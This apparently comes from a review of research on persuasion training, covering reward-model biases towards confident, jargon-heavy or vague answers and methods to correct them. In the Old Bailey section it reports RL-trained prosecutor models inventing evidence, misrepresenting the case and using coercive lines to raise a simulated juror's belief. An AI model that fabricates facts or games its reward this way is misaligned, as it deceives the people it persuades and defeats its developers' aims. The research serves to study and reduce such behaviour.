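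When raters miss more errors in assertive answers than in cautious ones, training on their ratings rewards assertiveness. Suppose 30% of assertive answers and 30% of cautious ones contain a factual error, and raters catch 40% of the errors in assertive answers and 60% of those in cautious ones. The raters then report errors in 12% of the assertive answers and 18% of the cautious ones, so a developer who trains on these reports to make a model more accurate will make it more assertive instead.

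Hosking and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive a text seemed and how good people thought it was. Better texts may simply seem more assertive, so the correlation doesn't show that assertiveness raised the ratings. The evidence on the effect of training on such ratings was preliminary. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose texts got similar quality ratings, but the models differed in many other ways.

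### Raters penalize doubt more than they reward certainty

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for hedges and expressions of certainty in four datasets of raters' choices. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the texts that raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Expressions of certainty, such as "I'm sure", were also slightly less common in the chosen texts (2.72% compared with 2.95%). The raters seem to have disliked doubt without favouring displays of confidence.

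A reward model trained on these datasets had the same bias, but much stronger. The researchers gave it questions about capital cities and only the opening words of an answer, such as "I think it's", so accuracy could not affect the scores. They also asked 25 people whether they would rely on an AI's answer that began this way or look up the capital themselves.

| Opening of the answer | Average score from the reward model | People who would rely on the answer |
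|---|---|---|
| Plain ("It's") | 4.03 | Nearly 90% |
| Certain ("I'm certain it's") | 0.82 | Nearly 90% |
| Hedged ("I'm not sure, maybe it's") | −1.86 | About 10% |

People treated plain answers as confident ones. A persuader therefore gains a lot by removing a hedge and nothing by adding a booster such as "I'm certain", at least when people don't know the answer. Training against this reward model should remove hedges without adding boosters, because a plain statement already gets the highest score. This fits researchers' finding that AI persuaders used fewer hedges and fewer boosters than human persuaders.

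Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested how reward models respond to numerical confidence scores. They added a score of 7 to 10 to one copy of each answer and a score of 0 to 3 to another, then compared the rewards. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the higher score, whether the answer was good or bad. A low score is a numerical hedge, so this agrees with the results for confidence expressed in words. It doesn't show that a high score would beat no score.

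The reward model that Zhou and colleagues tested was weak. *One Bias After Another* retested it and found that it could not distinguish correct solutions to maths problems from incorrect ones of ordinary length. But the paper also tested four newer reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark, and all five usually scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A good reward model would score the hedged version higher, because a wrong answer does less harm if it comes with a warning. When the correct answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

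### Length, lists, jargon and vagueness

Reward models may misjudge other features besides hedging, and *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* examined five: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had GPT-4o write two answers to each that differed mainly in that feature. Three people compared each pair, and the researchers checked whether reward models and AI judges agreed with the majority.

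Across the five features, having more of a feature correlated positively with reward models' choices (r = 0.36) and slightly negatively with people's (r = −0.12). The mismatch varied by feature. The models chose the answer with a list 89.5% of the time, but people liked lists too, so the two disagreed on only 15% of those pairs. They disagreed on more than half of the pairs for jargon and for vagueness.

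Some of this probably came from small tendencies in the training data. In a sample of 2,500 pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, human raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. Perhaps people who know more about a subject both use more jargon and write better answers. A reward model can predict raters' choices slightly better by favouring jargon, even if the raters were responding to something else.

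Jargon and vagueness are surprising things for a persuasion optimizer to favour. Training on these scores could make a system less fluent, because jargon usually makes text harder to read, and could lower its claim density, because vague statements are hard to check. For example, "Registration supports recovery, improves security and helps the community" makes three points about bicycle registration, but none is specific enough to fact-check. By contrast, selecting for people's actual belief change increased the number of checkable claims.

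As developers have tried to remove reward models' bias towards long answers, several newer models have become biased against them. *One Bias After Another* had a model pad correct maths solutions from about 170 words to about 480. The padding made the oldest reward model much more likely to choose the correct solution over a wrong one, but made several newer ones less likely to. The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected. Training the same chatbot with reward models from different years could therefore make its answers either longer or shorter.

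### What corrections achieve

One way to correct a reward model that overvalues a feature is to train it on pairs in which the answer with that feature is the rejected one. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* took pairs from the training data, rewrote the rejected answer to add jargon or another feature, and trained the reward models to prefer the original winner to the rewrite. On average, the share of pairs on which the models disagreed with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. It fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose by about 4 or 5 points for flattery and lists. The reward models had not favoured those two features more than people did, so the extra examples led the models to penalise both too heavily.

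*One Bias After Another* instead changed the reward model's internal representation of an answer, a long list of numbers h. The researchers averaged these lists over hedged answers and over direct versions of the same answers. The difference between the averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that stands for hedging. They then replaced h with

h − (p · h) p

which removes the part of h that lies along p and leaves the rest unchanged. The penalty for hedging became smaller in all five reward models. When a reward model could identify the correct answer without any hedges, it still preferred direct answers, but when it could not, it now preferred hedged ones. Its accuracy on a general benchmark stayed at 70.1% on average. The method also reduced the length bias, but it could not stop the reward models from favouring agreement with a mistaken user without also making them agree less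 with users who were right.

A developer can also change how the reward depends on stated confidence. Leng and colleagues first had the reward model score the answer without its confidence statement, and then calculated

reward = r + 2 × (r − a) × (s − 0.5)

where r is that score, a is a running average of recent scores and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores 1 point above the average gains 0.8 points if the model says it is 90% sure. An answer that scores 1 point below the average loses 0.8 points for the same statement. High confidence therefore pays only on better-than-average answers. This method and a related one improved calibration without making the models less accurate, though "better than average" still means whatever the reward model likes.

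Rewarding correct answers instead of raters' approval does not appear to bring a model's tone into line with its knowledge, even though a model can't get a correct answer by sounding sure. The evidence comes from reasoning models, which developers train largely on problems with checkable answers. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) measured how decisive these models' wording was on a scale from 0 to 1. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 76% of legal questions right and 6% of very hard expert questions, but its reasoning sounded about equally decisive on both (0.67 and 0.68). The paper also compared models before and after reasoning training, and found that the training alone did not bring their wording closer to their internal confidence.

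### Training a prosecutor against a simulated juror

A simulated listener reports what it believes, so a reward based on its reports is closer to measuring persuasion than one based on a rater's preference. Wei and colleagues studied what such a reward favours in 1,221 games based on trials at the Old Bailey, London's central criminal court, between 1674 and 1913. Each game has a case and a fixed list of evidence. A small language model plays the prosecutor and is supposed to use only that evidence, while a larger model, Qwen3.5-35B, plays the juror. The prosecutor makes three arguments, and after each one the juror responds and gives the probability that it would convict. A neutral juror starts at 50% and a stubborn one at 10%.

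The reward at the end of the game is

final belief − initial belief + 0.1 × format score

The format score encourages the model to reason and present its claims in the required layout, but nothing in the reward depends on whether the claims are true.

The prosecutors became much more persuasive after 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. Before training, one of them, Qwen3-4B, raised a stubborn juror's belief by 49 percentage points, to about 59%, on cases that were not used in training. Afterwards, it raised the juror's belief by 86 points, to about 96%. Invented evidence also increased, from about one claim per game to more than six. Almost every game with a stubborn juror contained some, compared with 73% of games with a neutral juror.

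One of the cases is the trial of Francis Smith, who killed Thomas Millwood in 1804 after weeks of rumours about a ghost in Hammersmith. A prosecutor claimed that "No one reported seeing a phantom on the night of January 3rd", which was not in the evidence. The sentence has no boosters and is not unusually smooth. The invented fact works as a reason, so it isn't a cue, but it isn't a better argument from the evidence.

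The cues-first and facts-first views both leave out invented facts if they assume that the optimizer can only choose or polish a fixed set of facts. In this game, the list of evidence limits how many true claims a prosecutor can make. Once the prosecutor has used the strongest items, inventing another is easier than finding a new argument in the remaining ones. A similar problem arises when a developer asks a model for more facts than it can state reliably.

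The habit carried over to two settings the prosecutors had not trained in, selling a house and giving nutrition advice, where the number of claims Qwen3-8B invented more than doubled. Some of this was probably confusion rather than deliberate lying. When the researchers showed the models their own inventions and asked whether these were facts about the case, the models sometimes said yes. They made this mistake more often after training, and more often when asked in the middle of the game than when asked the question on its own.

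### Which strategies raised the juror's belief

To see what else the reward favoured, Wei and colleagues classified the prosecutors' arguments into 42 strategies, 11 of which they considered distorting or coercive. They analysed 8,800 games with a stubborn juror. In some, they told the prosecutor to use a single strategy, so that the data would include rarely used ones. They calculated how strongly each strategy correlated with the juror's final belief, after adjusting for the case, the model and the type of instructions.

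Misrepresenting the evidence, inventing evidence and "belief coercion" had some of the strongest positive correlations with belief, and they also grew most during training. Logical appeal and several other legitimate strategies were positively correlated with belief too, so the reward did not specifically favour dishonesty.

Belief coercion includes lines such as "I urge you to update your belief". Such a line is a cue because it adds no reason to convict, but it has little to do with fluency, confident tone or precise numbers. It may also work only on simulated jurors, since a human juror would probably find it strange. The simulated juror has to report a belief after every argument, so a sentence about updating that belief resembles an instruction, and language models learn to follow instructions.

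The correlations can't show how much each strategy contributed, because a single argument can use several at once. The same model both played the juror and identified the strategies. If it was unusually sensitive to forceful language, it might have labelled more passages as coercive and also been more persuaded by them. The categories are also too broad to show whether the prosecutors' sentences became more confident or easier to read during training.

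Telling the prosecutors which strategies to avoid helped at first, but the effect faded as training continued. With further training, they learned to recognize invented evidence almost perfectly, but they used about as many distorting and coercive strategies as before. Subtracting 0.3 from the reward for each such strategy in a game worked better, and the prosecutors then used less than half as many.

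The penalty made training much less effective at increasing persuasion. Training with it increased the two models' effect on the juror by about 27%. Without the penalty, and with simpler instructions, training had increased the effect by 76% for one model and more than doubled it for the other. The penalty also reduced coercion more than distortion. One reason could be that it counts each strategy only once per game, so a prosecutor that has already invented one fact is not penalised further for inventing five more.

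### How assertive wording affects a language model

If simulated listeners respond to tone more than people do, training against them will reward tone more than its effect on people justifies. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) tested how easily Qwen3.5-27B, a model from the same family as the Old Bailey juror, gives up a correct answer. Ni took 300 multiple-choice questions that the model had answered correctly in all seven attempts and added a note to each recommending a wrong answer. The assertive version of the note read "The answer is B" and the hedged version read "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure".

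The assertive wording raised the model's error rate by 16 percentage points compared with the hedged wording, and by 27 points when the note also contained a persuasive but false argument. The argument itself also had a large effect. Adding it raised the error rate from about 14% to 67% when the note came before the question, and from 22% to 40% when the note came after the answer options.

By a rough calculation from the average error rates, assertive wording multiplied the odds of a wrong answer by three or four, both with and without an argument. The increase with an argument, 27 points, may be larger only because the same change in odds produces a bigger change in percentage points when the error rate is near 50% than when it is near zero. So giving the model an argument to examine did not reduce the effect of tone, although the elaboration likelihood model would predict a reduction for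 people who think about a message.

How these effects compare with those on people depends on what people already know. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), adding hedges to an AI's wrong statements reduced acceptance from 59% to 34%. For obscure capital cities, acceptance differed by about 80 points between plain and hedged answers. But tone had no detectable effect on agreement when people judged moral questions on which they had their own views.

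The closest comparison is with people who were sure of a correct answer. When an AI told them, without hedging or giving reasons, that another answer was correct, 17% changed their minds. Tone could have added at most 17 points, and only if a hedged message would have changed nobody's mind. That maximum is close to the 16 points for the bare note, so Qwen's response to tone is not clearly larger than people's. However, the same kind of unhedged note made Qwen answer wrongly about half the time when it came from "the session organiser" and followed the answer options.

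The choice of simulated listener strongly affects what a persuader learns. Ni cites work by Kumar and Chopra (2026) in which a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of this model's correct answers but fewer than 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's. A persuader trained against the first model could learn to invent sources and state everything without hedging, though neither habit would gain it much of anything against Gemini.

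Developers may be able to make a simulated listener less sensitive to bare assertions by having it explain its own view first. Ni tested this with another 100 questions, which the model answered correctly only some of the time. When the model had not yet written anything, a note giving a wrong answer without an argument led to errors on 27.6% of the questions it had originally got right. When its own reasoning and answer were already in the conversation, the figure was 1.9%. Adding a false argument to the note raised these figures to 40.2% and 20.5%. A listener that has already given its reasons would therefore reward arguments, including some false ones, much more than bare claims. It would also be harder to correct, because the same procedure made the model keep more of its wrong answers.

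### From one simulated listener to another

If a persuader learns only the quirks of one simulated listener, its gains should disappear when it talks to another. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* tested this by training a small model, Llama-3.2-3B, with Llama-3.1-8B as the listener, on claims from debate websites and similar sources. The listener stated its position on a 7-point scale from strong opposition to strong support. The researchers used two reinforcement learning methods and tested the trained models on two further listeners. The table shows how far each listener moved towards the persuader's position over three rounds.

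| Listener | Before training | After training, first method | After training, second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 0.21 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.34 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

The persuader improved against all three listeners, so at least some of what it learned was not specific to the one used in training. But the gain was about twice as large with Mistral as with the training listener, and much smaller with Qwen. The persuader may have found better arguments, or tendencies that the models share because developers train them on similar text and in similar ways.

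These listeners also differ greatly in how easily they are persuaded. The untrained persuader moved Mistral by 1.34 points, or 22% of the scale's range, and Llama by only 3.5%. Conversations with much stronger models moved British adults by about 9 points out of 100 on average. A developer estimating the effect on people could badly overestimate it by using Mistral, or conclude from Llama that the persuader was almost harmless.

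No one has shown that these gains carry over to people. The study did include 45 human participants, but they only read conversations between models and judged whether the listener's changes of position were reasonable. A simulated listener's changes of position can be believable without having the same causes as a person's. Language models also do little better than chance at recognizing which replies changed real people's views. If the improvement with the Llama listener carried over in full, it would be about 3 percentage points, and an experiment with about 500 people per group would probably detect it.

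In the researchers' examples, the trained persuader included more information and expressed its confidence more carefully. This is nearly the opposite of what one would expect if training had favoured assertive wording, and it seems more encouraging than the Old Bailey results. But the debate topics came without a fixed list of evidence. The persuader could make any claim, so a reader could not easily tell whether the additional information was real.
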